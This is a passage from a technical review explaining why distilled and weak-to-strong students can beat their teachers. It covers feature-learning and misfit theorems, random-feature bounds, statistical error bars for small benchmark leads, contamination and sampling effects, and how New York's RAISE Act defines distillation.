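The student in the air-quality result was hardly imitating its teacher. The best ξ in the second round was −16.2, so the student's target was 17.2 times the true label minus 16.2 times its teacher's prediction. This moved the target away from the teacher's prediction, and the researchers needed correct labels on validation data to choose ξ.

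### Features the teacher missed

Removing noise from the labels can't fully explain why born-again networks outperform their teachers, because nearly all the labels were correct and the teachers classified the training images correctly. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on wrong labels. Photographs usually contain several clues to the right answer, and a network may learn only some of them. For instance, a car has wheels and headlights, but a photograph from the front may hide the wheels.

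In their simplest example, each class has two features. Within each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network learns just one feature per class, depending on its random starting weights, and that is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Too few images remain to teach it the other feature, so it memorises them instead. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but 90% on new ones.

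For each class, a second network has an even chance of learning the feature its teacher missed. If it also learns its teacher's feature, it has both features for half of the classes, and its error on new images falls from 10% to 5%. The formal theorem gives about the same ratio. If a share µ of the images show only one feature clearly, the teacher's error is about 0.5µ and the student's is at most 0.26µ.

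The teacher's soft labels pass the feature on to the student. Suppose a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. A teacher that recognises cats by their eyes will give a photograph of the car a small probability of "cat". To reproduce that probability, the student has to learn about eyes, even if it already recognises every cat in the training set by its ears. This would explain why the born-again students lost more than half their gain when Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the small probabilities among the wrong classes.

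The proof concerns a two-layer network and artificial data. The student in the proof also learns its own features by training on the true labels before it begins to imitate the teacher, whereas born-again students imitate from the start.

On CIFAR-100, Allen-Zhu and Li compared single networks with students of one network and students of a ten-network ensemble. Accuracy for three of their six designs, in per cent:

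| Network | Trained on labels | Student of one network | Student of the ensemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 73.14 | 73.74 | 76.85 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 78.12 | 79.03 | 81.13 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 83.56 | 83.81 | 84.69 |

In the two-feature theory, the student of one network should get half of the ensemble's gain, and across the six designs it got between 29% and 70%. The student of the ensemble should get nearly all of the gain, about twice as much as the other student, but it got only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much. Real images must have more than two features per class, so nobody should expect an exact match, but a student evidently doesn't learn everything the ensemble has learned.

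Another experiment supports the idea that images contain spare clues. Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of a middle layer of a trained network and trained new networks on parts of it. For one network design, restricting each new network to an eighth of the channels lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to 76.9%, but the accuracy of an ensemble of these networks fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%.

The theory fits repeated rounds less well. A third network would have another chance to find a missing feature, so the error in the example should halve again, to 2.5%. In practice, later generations gained little or got worse.

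Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that behave like neural networks but have fixed features, which training can only reweight. Self-distillation generally did not help these models, which are close to the functions in Mobahi and colleagues' theory. That theory allows a gain from regularisation but doesn't guarantee one. On these images, stronger regularisation alone was apparently not enough to improve the student, and the ability to learn new features seems to matter.

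### Students that exaggerate

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the probability that a teacher gave to its own top answer for each image or text with the probability that its student gave to the same answer. In most of more than 20 settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's level of confidence. When the teacher's probability was low, students of image classifiers gave an even lower one, and when it was high, students in most of the language tasks gave an even higher one. This happened even when the two networks had the same design.

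They trace this to gradient descent, the method of small steps that trains nearly all networks. In linear regression, gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. After training for a time T, the teacher has learned a share 1 − e^(−λT) of a pattern of strength λ. The student learns from the teacher's incomplete version, so after a time t its share is

(1 − e^(−λT)) × (1 − e^(−λt))

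With T = t = 3, the student learns 90% of a strong pattern (λ = 1) and 7% of a weak one (λ = 0.1). When the teacher had learned 90% of the strong pattern, it had already learned 21% of the weak one. The student therefore relies more heavily on strong patterns, much as in Mobahi and colleagues' theory but without an explicit penalty.

Wrong labels mostly form weak patterns, because they disagree with the labels of similar examples. When Nagarajan and colleagues mislabelled part of CIFAR-100, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student was 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same architecture. An exact copy would have corrected the labels only as far as the teacher did, but the student exaggerated the correction.

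The same tendency does harm when the teacher has not yet learned patterns that matter. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two CIFAR-100 teachers, one that classified every training image correctly and one that classified only half of them correctly. Distillation from the first teacher improved the student, but distillation from the second made it worse. They suggest that incomplete learning also explains why self-distillation hurts some networks on ImageNet, such as a ResNet18 that gets only 78% of its training images right. Switching to the true labels partway through training helped the second teacher's students but hurt the first's. The result for the first teacher matches Furlanello and colleagues' DenseNets, whose students also did worse with true labels in the loss.

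Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that Allen-Zhu and Li's feature theory is general enough, because distillation can also help linear models, which learn no features. They also report that students on CIFAR-100 still improved when distillation began late in training, though features presumably form early. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the student in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof also starts imitating its teacher only after it has finished training on labels.

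## Mathematical explanations: strong students with weak teachers

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the student had more parameters and more pretraining than its teacher. Such a student may be able to represent the right answers more easily than the teacher's mistakes. Several groups have tried to calculate the size and limits of this advantage.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked with tasks whose answers are numbers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. Write f for the true function, t for the teacher's and s for the student's. The distance between two functions g and h is their average squared difference,

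D(g, h) = E[(g(x) − h(x))²]

so D(t, f) is the teacher's error and D(s, f) the student's. D(s, t) is the misfit, the disagreement that remains between teacher and student after training.

The theorem assumes that the student picks, from all the functions it can represent, the one closest to the teacher. This set of functions must contain the truth. It must also be convex, which means that if two functions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a pretrained network satisfies this condition. Then

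D(s, f) ≤ D(t, f) − D(s, t)

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

To prove it, expand the teacher's error:

D(t, f) = D(s, f) + D(s, t) + 2E[(f − s)(s − t)]

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Suppose we move the student a small fraction u of the way towards the truth. Because the set is convex, the new function is still in it, and its distance from the teacher is

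D(s, t) + 2uE[(f − s)(s − t)] + u²D(s, f)

If the expectation were negative, a small enough u would make this less than D(s, t), which is impossible because s is the closest function in the set to the teacher. Geometrically, the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality is Pythagoras's theorem. If the set consists of all linear functions of the student's internal features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error is exactly 0.18.

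Researchers can measure the misfit without correct labels, so when the theorem's assumptions hold, they can also calculate a minimum gain without them. The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that a perfect copy cannot outperform its teacher, since a student flexible enough to reproduce its teacher has no misfit and therefore no guaranteed gain. A student benefits when the set of functions it can learn includes the truth and excludes much of the teacher's error, which isn't always the case for a larger network.

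In simulations with small random networks, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. The match was less close on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a large chemistry model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from each of eight much smaller models. In all eight cases, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the formula predicted (the teacher's error minus the misfit). The formula was still useful for choosing between students, because the one with the lowest predicted error (0.90) also had the lowest actual error (1.07).

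### When the assumptions fail

If the true function lies outside the student's set, at a distance ε from the nearest function in it, the bound has an extra term proportional to √ε, which can be large enough to cancel the student's gain over its teacher. Li and Cai's linear student, which ended up worse than its teacher, could not represent the true function exactly.

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the one with poorer features learned from the one with better features. The misfit was then roughly the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. The same misfit can therefore mean a gain or a loss, depending on which model represents the task better, and that isn't always the larger one. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, an eight-layer network learned poorer features than a two-layer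 one, which reversed the models' roles.

Without convexity, a student can do far worse than its teacher. Suppose the true answer is always 0 and the teacher always answers 0.6, while the student can only answer 0 every time or 1 every time. The student chooses 1 because it is closer to 0.6. The teacher's error is 0.36 and the misfit is 0.16, so the theorem's bound would be 0.20, but the student's error is 1. Convexity is not guaranteed when all of a network's layers are trained. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) partly addresses this by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which leaves an error term that vanishes as k grows. It also extends the theorem to cross-entropy, and so to classification. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* similarly extends the theorem to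 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, still assuming convexity.

Training the student on n labels instead of unlimited ones adds another error term, which shrinks only as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

### How neighbours correct a wrong label

The misfit theorem treats the student's set of functions as given. Other researchers have studied which properties of the data stop a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) analysed students that fit a teacher's labels while giving the same answer to altered versions of an image, much as Noisy Student did. They call two photographs neighbours if cropping, recolouring or otherwise altering each can produce nearly the same picture.

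They assume that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. They also assume expansion: for any fairly small set V of photographs from one class,

P(V and its neighbours) ≥ c × P(V)

for some c above 1, up to the size of the whole class. Now imagine a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and consider the trucks it gets wrong. Their neighbours are trucks too, and the student gets them wrong as well, so the set of mistakes already contains all its own neighbours. Expansion says that the set with its neighbours must be larger than the set itself. The only way out is for the student to make no mistakes on trucks, or so many that the condition no longer applies.

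The teacher's labels rule out the second possibility. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of the trucks and c is 4. The mislabelled trucks and their neighbours then make up at least 40% of all trucks, so at least 30% are correctly labelled neighbours. A student that kept all the mistakes and treated neighbours alike would mislabel those neighbours too, and so differ from the teacher's labels on at least 30% of the trucks. A student that corrected the mistakes would differ on only 10%, so it would agree with the teacher more often.

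Photographs in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours in this sense. Wei and colleagues found correctly classified neighbours for typical mistakes by searching among all the pictures an image generator could produce. The nearest pictures in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The argument therefore relies on the network's consistency extending to images it never trained on.

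*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relaxed the requirement that the student be consistent everywhere, so that the student only has to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. It also allowed the teacher to leave examples unlabelled. The teacher for film reviews was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label.

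A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by learning the same two words, and then it gains nothing. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a text by its meaning. For this student, neighbours are paraphrases, and a negative review that happens to contain "incredible" looks much like other negative reviews. If the student is fully consistent, the bound for each class is

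student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error. The constant c has a slightly different meaning here. Any large enough set of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right must have neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and c is the least ratio between the two shares. With α = 0.20, disagreement of 0.15 and c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.11.

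Disagreement raises this bound, whereas misfit lowers Charikar and colleagues' bound. Their assumptions ensure that disagreement moves the student closer to the truth. Here, a disagreement could be a correction or a new mistake, and the bound must cover both cases.

The results differed between positive and negative reviews. Lang and colleagues report the worst of five runs, in per cent, with a bound from a tighter version of the formula:

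| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound | Student's error | Student's error on reviews with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 37 | 35 | 29 |

The student made about a third as many mistakes as the rule on negative reviews. It did slightly worse than the rule on positive reviews, where the bound did not predict an improvement. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had left unlabelled. The measured values of c are estimates because the worst possible set is too hard to compute, so the researchers checked only the sets that came from students they had trained.

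### Random features and the quadratic limit

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat a weaker teacher even in this simple model, with no pretraining. The teacher has few random features and learns from unlimited correct labels, so only its size limits it. The student has far more features, learns only from the teacher, and stops training early.

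A short calculation gives the size of the gain. Measure errors so that a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The teacher is the best fit that its features allow, and from this it follows that a teacher with an error of L produces

(1 − L) × the truth + unrelated patterns with a mean square of L(1 − L)

With L = 0.10, the output is 0.9 times the truth plus false patterns with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the truth adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error and the false patterns add 0.09, for a total of 0.10.

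If the truth is a strong pattern and the teacher's false patterns are mostly weak, gradient descent learns the truth first. A student that stops training at the right moment has learned little of the false patterns, so it can remove almost all of the 0.09. It can't restore the missing tenth of the truth, because nothing in the teacher's output shows that it is missing. The student's error is then about 0.01, the square of the teacher's. If training continues, the student learns the false patterns too and ends up as a copy of its teacher.

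Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, proved that a student can reach an error of this order if its training stops at the right time, and that no stopping time gives an error below L². Their formulas approximate the random networks and agree closely with simulations. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a slightly weaker lower bound, ¾L², without that approximation.

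The square of a small error is much smaller than the error itself, so a student can improve greatly on a good teacher. A teacher with an error of 0.98, though, is barely better than one that always answers 0, and by Oliveira and Paquette's bound its student can't get below 0.96. A student can learn almost nothing from a teacher too small for the task. If the truth depends on 100 input variables in pairs, the teacher needs more than about 100², or 10,000, random features before it learns much. With a million, its error is around 1/100 and its student's can be around 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors. When the truth combines simple and complicated parts, the best time to stop training differs between them, and the student's error may not get as low as the square of the teacher's.

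A student can answer yes-or-no questions correctly even when its numerical output is far from the truth. If its output is 0.02 times the truth, its squared error is 0.96, but the sign is always right. Wu and Sahai prove, for a simplified classification problem, that labels close to random guessing can still produce an accurate student. Under other conditions in the same problem, the student also ends up guessing.

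Early stopping also matters for students that learn their own features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh et al. (2025) found that when data is abundant, such a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if it trains too long.

### Was the teacher well tuned?

Medvedev and colleagues gave their teacher unlimited labels. A real teacher has a limited number of labels, n, which often contain errors. Its error rate typically falls roughly in proportion to n^(−γ), so when n is large, the exponent γ matters more than any constant factor. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can have a larger γ than its teacher. Both models use random features and a penalty on large weights, and the student trains only on new inputs labeled by the teacher.

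If the developer has chosen the teacher's size and penalty as well as possible, the student's exponent can't be better than the teacher's. If the penalty is so weak that noise in the labels causes most of the teacher's error, a suitable student always has a better exponent. For one choice of values in the formulas, 1,000 times as many labels reduce a poorly tuned teacher's error by a factor of 10, but reduce the error of its student, or of a well-tuned teacher, by a factor of 100. The student may reach the best possible rate even when the teacher's error does not fall at all as labels are added.

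These students correct for the teacher's poor tuning. Dang and colleagues found a similar effect for self-distillation in ridge regression. The new result concerns exponents, so it does not rule out a student beating a well-tuned teacher by a constant factor.

A student can also outperform its teacher without a better penalty, early stopping or extra capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that are linear models of the same kind, both trained until they fit their labels exactly. The student trains on m new examples labeled by the teacher, where m is smaller than p, the number of weights to learn. Many sets of weights would fit these labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest norm. The student therefore matches its teacher only along the directions spanned by its examples, and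 its weights are zero in all directions perpendicular to them.

That helps only if the copied part contains more truth and less noise than the rest. When inputs vary equally in every direction, the student's expected error is

(1 − m/p) × (error of always answering 0) + (m/p) × (teacher's error)

which is lower than the teacher's only if the teacher is worse than answering 0 every time. When inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the examples mostly lie along the strong directions. If most of the truth lies there too, the student can beat its teacher for some values of m. With too few labels it misses the truth, and with too many it inherits the noise. The range of m that works depends on the noise and on how unequal the directions are, and sometimes it splits into two separate intervals.

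If the student has more random features than its teacher, the number of features, rather than the number of labels, can limit it. Whichever is scarcer does the filtering, and more of the other only helps. Zeinalpour and Najafi connect their result to the language models of Busbridge and colleagues, where larger students lost their lead once they had enough distillation text. The pattern is the same, but a linear model can't establish that it has the same cause in both cases.

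In all these models, the student gains by removing error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* analyses both weak and strong teachers in linear regression, and finds that a strong teacher can instead help by revealing weak patterns that the student could not have distinguished from noise in the original data.

### Bringing out what pretraining left behind

Random-feature models leave out what the student learned in pretraining, which seems to matter most in large language models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) includes it explicitly. In the paper's setup, a model learns to score answers, and the true score is a sum of several parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining gives the strong model a much smaller s-dimensional subspace that contains the task's direction, but not the direction itself. The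 weak model has little more than an approximation of that direction.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The strong model generates examples, nearly all of them within the small space for that task.
2. The weak model scores them.
3. The strong model adjusts its features to fit a transformed version of the scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that about s^(3/2) examples are enough for many of the strong model's features to line up with the right direction. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In a typical case of their theory, the weak model would need about 10 billion ordinary examples to find the direction, even with some pretraining of its own.

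The student therefore had almost everything it needed before training, and the weak labels pick out one direction from a small set of candidates. In this sense, they elicit an ability. Adding the ability from nothing would take far more labels, because they would have to identify the direction among all 10,000 dimensions. But the student did not have the direction before training, and in either case its scores on the task would be low before training and high afterward. Under this theory, whether training elicits an ability or adds one depends partly on how much information the labels must supply.

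Whether the theory explains how a student beats its teacher is less clear. The accuracy it guarantees on the direction in question is no better than the weak model's. The strong model instead gains the new task alongside the others it already knew. Awano and Suzuki prove that it keeps the features for those other tasks, provided that it devotes enough of its network to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damages features that resemble the new one. But ordinary fine-tuning in their analysis differs in two ways, since it uses correct scores and draws examples from the whole space. The choice of examples may matter more than the source of the scores. The supporting experiments all use artificial data.

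### Limits on repeated rounds

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in their model, a chain of students that each teach the next can't keep squaring the error, which would take it from 0.10 to 0.01, then 0.0001, and soon almost to zero. However long the chain, the last student's error is at least ¼L², where L is the first teacher's error. For L = 0.10, the floor is 0.0025, compared with 0.0075 for a single round.

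The reason is that every student starts from zero and learns at most the whole of each pattern in its teacher's output, so no student's output is larger than its teacher's. The first teacher's output has a mean square of 1 − L, and the truth has a mean square of 1. The last student must therefore miss the truth by at least

(1 − √(1 − L))²

which is always at least ¼L². The part of the truth that the first teacher lost never comes back.

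The number of labels also limits how much a chain of students can improve. For a wide range of problems, the best exponent in Wu and colleagues' analysis is also the best that any method can guarantee from n labels. This limit applies to a chain of students because all its information about the right answers comes from the first teacher's n labels, so adding students can't improve on that exponent.

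The misfit theorem is less restrictive. A second student with the same set of functions as the first gains nothing, because it can copy the first exactly. A student with a different convex set that also contains the true function can lower the error again. Summing the inequality over a chain of students shows that the total misfit can't exceed the first teacher's error. If that error is 0.30, the guaranteed improvement over all rounds is at most 0.30, and each round needs a student that represents the task in a new way.

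Medvedev and colleagues exempt students that start from a pretrained model from their limit, because such a student doesn't begin at zero and can already have learned the part of the truth that its teacher lacks. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, each student was a larger pretrained model than the last, so the limit would not have applied to those students.

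## How firmly a student's lead can be measured

Recent language-model students have often led their teachers by only one to three points. A lead that small may be due to chance in the choice of questions, the models' answers or the training run. Even a lead that isn't due to chance may come from memorised questions or from test conditions that favoured the student.

### Two points on 500 questions

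Suppose a teacher answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and its student answers 82%, a difference of ten questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test could have used. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary between such samples. For a share p of n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.79 points for the teacher and 1.72 for the student. If the two models had answered separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

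√(1.79² + 1.72²) = 2.48 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured lead. Here it runs from −2.9 to +6.9 points, so the student could easily be worse than the teacher.

Usually both models answer the same questions, and those that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose the models differ on 40 questions, with the student right on 25 of them and the teacher on 15. Scoring each question as +1, −1 or 0 gives a paired standard error of

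√((40/500 − 0.02²)/500) = 1.26 points

and an interval from −0.5 to +4.5. Pairing halves the uncertainty without any further testing, but the lead could still be luck. Forty tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time.

Most pairs of models differ on more questions than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs and found that the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. In this example, that would be 1.8 points, which corresponds to the models differing on about 80 questions. A student that imitates its teacher closely may differ from it less often. For a two-point lead to just reach the usual 5% significance threshold, the test would need about 760 questions at the lower rate of disagreement, 1,500 at the higher rate, and 3,000 if the models answered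 separate sets of questions.

More attempts at each question also help, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging the attempts removes this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

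These formulas can understate the noise. When many questions concern the same passage of text, a model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. The formulas can also understate the noise when another language model judges the answers, because the result depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications.

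### Contests with 30 problems

Many of the reasoning experiments use AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves half the problems, the score from a single run has a standard error of 9 points.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models repeatedly while changing one condition at a time. These are the largest effects they report on a model's score:

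| Condition changed | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random seed used to sample the answers | up to 15 |
| Temperature | up to 15 |
| Cut-off for unlikely tokens | up to 8 |
| Computer hardware | up to 8 |
| Testing software | usually 1 to 2, but 4.5 for one model |

Leaving out the chat format a model was trained with also lowered its score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They found that the standard deviation between AIME 2024 runs was mostly between 2 and 8 points. If it is 5 points for both models, the difference between their average scores over ten runs each still has a standard error of 2.2 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of problems.

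They then retested published models under uniform conditions. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1, but only one of the resulting models, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the benchmarks. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, showed no significant improvement. The gains from distillation held up much better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025, while OpenThinker, a version of it trained on R1's reasoning, scored 30.5% and 26.0%. A student's improvement over its earlier self can therefore far exceed the noise even when its lead over its teacher does not. A student can also lead its teacher on some skills and trail it on others, just as a later model, OpenThinker2, beat OpenThinker by 22 points on AIME 2024 but scored 7 points lower on MATH-500.

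Many papers from 2026 average more attempts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses 32 per problem and finds that AIME scores still have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points when the same model retakes the test. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.7 points. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores varied between runs even at temperature zero.

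Retesting a model also can't show how it would have turned out if trained again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated one training recipe with different seeds, which changed only some initial weights and the order of the examples. The scores varied by about twice the 3.4 points the researchers had expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. Other recipes are more stable. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a gain of about seven points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain appeared in all three training runs and was much larger than the variation between them. The paper's other comparisons, like most of the small leads in this field, rest on one run each.

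Reporting a model's best score during training also biases the result upward. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that the smallest self-distilled model of Zhao and colleagues scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best but 41.1% at the end of training. Some of that difference could be luck. If ten saved versions of a model were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the highest score would overstate the model's true accuracy by about 1.8 points on average.

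### One attempt or many

The scores so far measure how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Another measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves problem i with probability pᵢ each time, then

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Single-attempt accuracy and success within many attempts can rank models differently. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first model scores higher with one attempt per problem (60% to 50%) but lower when one success in 256 attempts is enough (85% to 100%).

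Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

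Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed well above its original model at every k, and Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. They tested only this one distilled model. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a similar contrast on AIME 2024, though only up to ten attempts:

| Model and training | Gain at k = 1 | Gain at k = 5 | Gain at k = 10 |
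|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B, distillation | 5.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues think distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. They trained a student on a stronger model's solutions, using only problems that the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model caught up when given many attempts. DeepSeek's student of the same size, which had trained on 800,000 examples, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts each, compared with 56.7% for the original model. That is a difference of four problems. Comparing the two students also doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge, because the first had at most 30,000 solutions to learn from.

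Several replies dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion about reinforcement learning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and has more chances to do so when given many attempts. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the original model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all of the original models' success, but they may matter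 more on harder tests.

Others argue that an overall pass@k score hides gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve some for the first time but left it unable to solve others, so the overall score can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. In *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a trillion-parameter model first learned to solve a wider range of problems, then mostly became more reliable within that range. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the starting point. Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model, but when applied after supervised fine-tuning, it lowered pass@32 while raising single-attempt accuracy.

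Part of the disagreement is about what should count as being able to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts gets 92% of the credit for it at k = 256. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a given percentage of the time, such as 10% or 50%. A student's lead on single attempts could come from solving problems that its teacher practically never does or only from solving the same ones more often, and this measure would show which.

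### Memorised problems, token budgets and prompts

A model trained on a test's problems may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. On a 30-problem contest, two memorized answers add almost seven percentage points to the score. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on tests published after their training data ended. This contamination creates a false lead if only the student was trained on the problems, and it can hide a real lead if only the teacher was.

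Distillation can also pass test answers from teacher to student. *Data Laundering* (2024) describes small students that acquired knowledge of a test from a teacher trained on it, even when the text used for distillation was meaningless. Removing test questions from a student's own training data is therefore not enough to prevent contamination if its teacher has seen them.

A newer test is a better safeguard. In retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning method called LIMR raised a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. The gain on the older test could come from contamination, or the developers may have tuned their method to that test. Repeating an experiment with another model family also helps, because training on random rewards has raised the scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama or OLMo.

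Longer answers can also produce a lead. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, using copies with thinking mode on as teachers. With thinking still off, the students' average score on four contests rose from 15.8% to 19.6%, but their answers grew from about 5,500 tokens to 14,100. The original models could have made two or three attempts at each problem with the same number of tokens. A strict length limit can distort the comparison the other way, by cutting off whichever model needs more space to finish.

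The same experiment shows how much a teacher's score depends on how researchers run the model. With thinking on, the original models averaged 53.5% and used about 18,000 tokens per answer. The students beat them by 4 points when thinking was off for both, but trailed by 34 points when it was on only for the original models.

Sampling settings matter even without such a switch. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of choosing the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. It scores 67% on average if it samples its answers, but 75% if it always gives the likelier one, because it is then right whenever that probability is above 1/2. A student could gain those eight points just by learning to always give its teacher's likelier answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation for one of their programming models by testing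 the original model at a range of temperatures, none of which brought it close to the self-distilled version.

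## Whether a student-exceeds-teacher test can separate distillation from capability growth

Even if a regulator can reliably measure a student's lead over its teacher, it still has to decide whether that lead is the right thing to regulate. Most rules for advanced AI, in force or proposed, don't address this question. They depend on how much computation went into a model and contain little about models that learn from other models.

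### How the rules treat distillation

New York's RAISE Act came closest to comparing a student with its teacher. The Act places safety and transparency duties on developers of the largest models, which it calls frontier models. The original version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A student distilled from such a model also counted as a frontier model if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

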